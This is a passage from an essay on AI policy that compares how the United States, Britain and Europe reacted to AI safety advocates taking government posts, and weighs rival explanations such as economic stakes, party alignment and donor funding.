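Who pays the staff may matter too. The British government pays its civil servants, so critics could not accuse a donor of buying their time, which was a central charge against Horizon. But public pay does not fully protect against a backlash, because Christiano's post at the US institute was also a government job. Nor did private pay stop Anderljung, whose employer had received money from Open Philanthropy.

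### Too many differences for three cases

AI safety organisations have extensive access in Britain and have met little backlash, so access does not always produce a strong reaction. The comparison does not show why the reaction was stronger in the United States, because the table lists four other differences between the two countries, and any one or more of them could explain it.

The difference in economic stakes is probably the most important rival explanation. An American president who slows AI down puts some of the country's most valuable companies at risk, whereas a British prime minister who does so mainly gives up imports and some investment. France's defence of Mistral shows that a European government can act much like the American one when it has a developer to protect. But France was resisting rules, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would treat a safety advocate in a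 government post.

Party alignment is almost as hard to separate. Sunak, a Conservative, made AI safety his own project, so the British right had less reason to see it as a left-wing cause. Cause and effect are also unclear, because governments that sympathise with safety advocates are both more likely to hire them and less likely to turn against them. Biden's government was sympathetic as well, and the harshest official reaction in America came only after its opponents took office. Labour did not react in the same way when it took office in 2024, which is the best reason to think that British tolerance did not depend only on Sunak's enthusiasm.

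The three cases also influenced one another, so they are not independent observations. Christiano advised the British taskforce before he joined the American institute, and Bengio worked for both the British government and the EU. The Trump administration lobbied against Europe's code and interrupted the supply of models to Britain, so some of the pressure on European institutions came from the United States.

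Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan. A study of who staffs these institutes and who objects to them could separate the effect of donor funding from that of party politics. It could not easily separate the effect of the economic stake from that of everything else peculiar to the United States, because no other democracy is home to so many of the leading developers.
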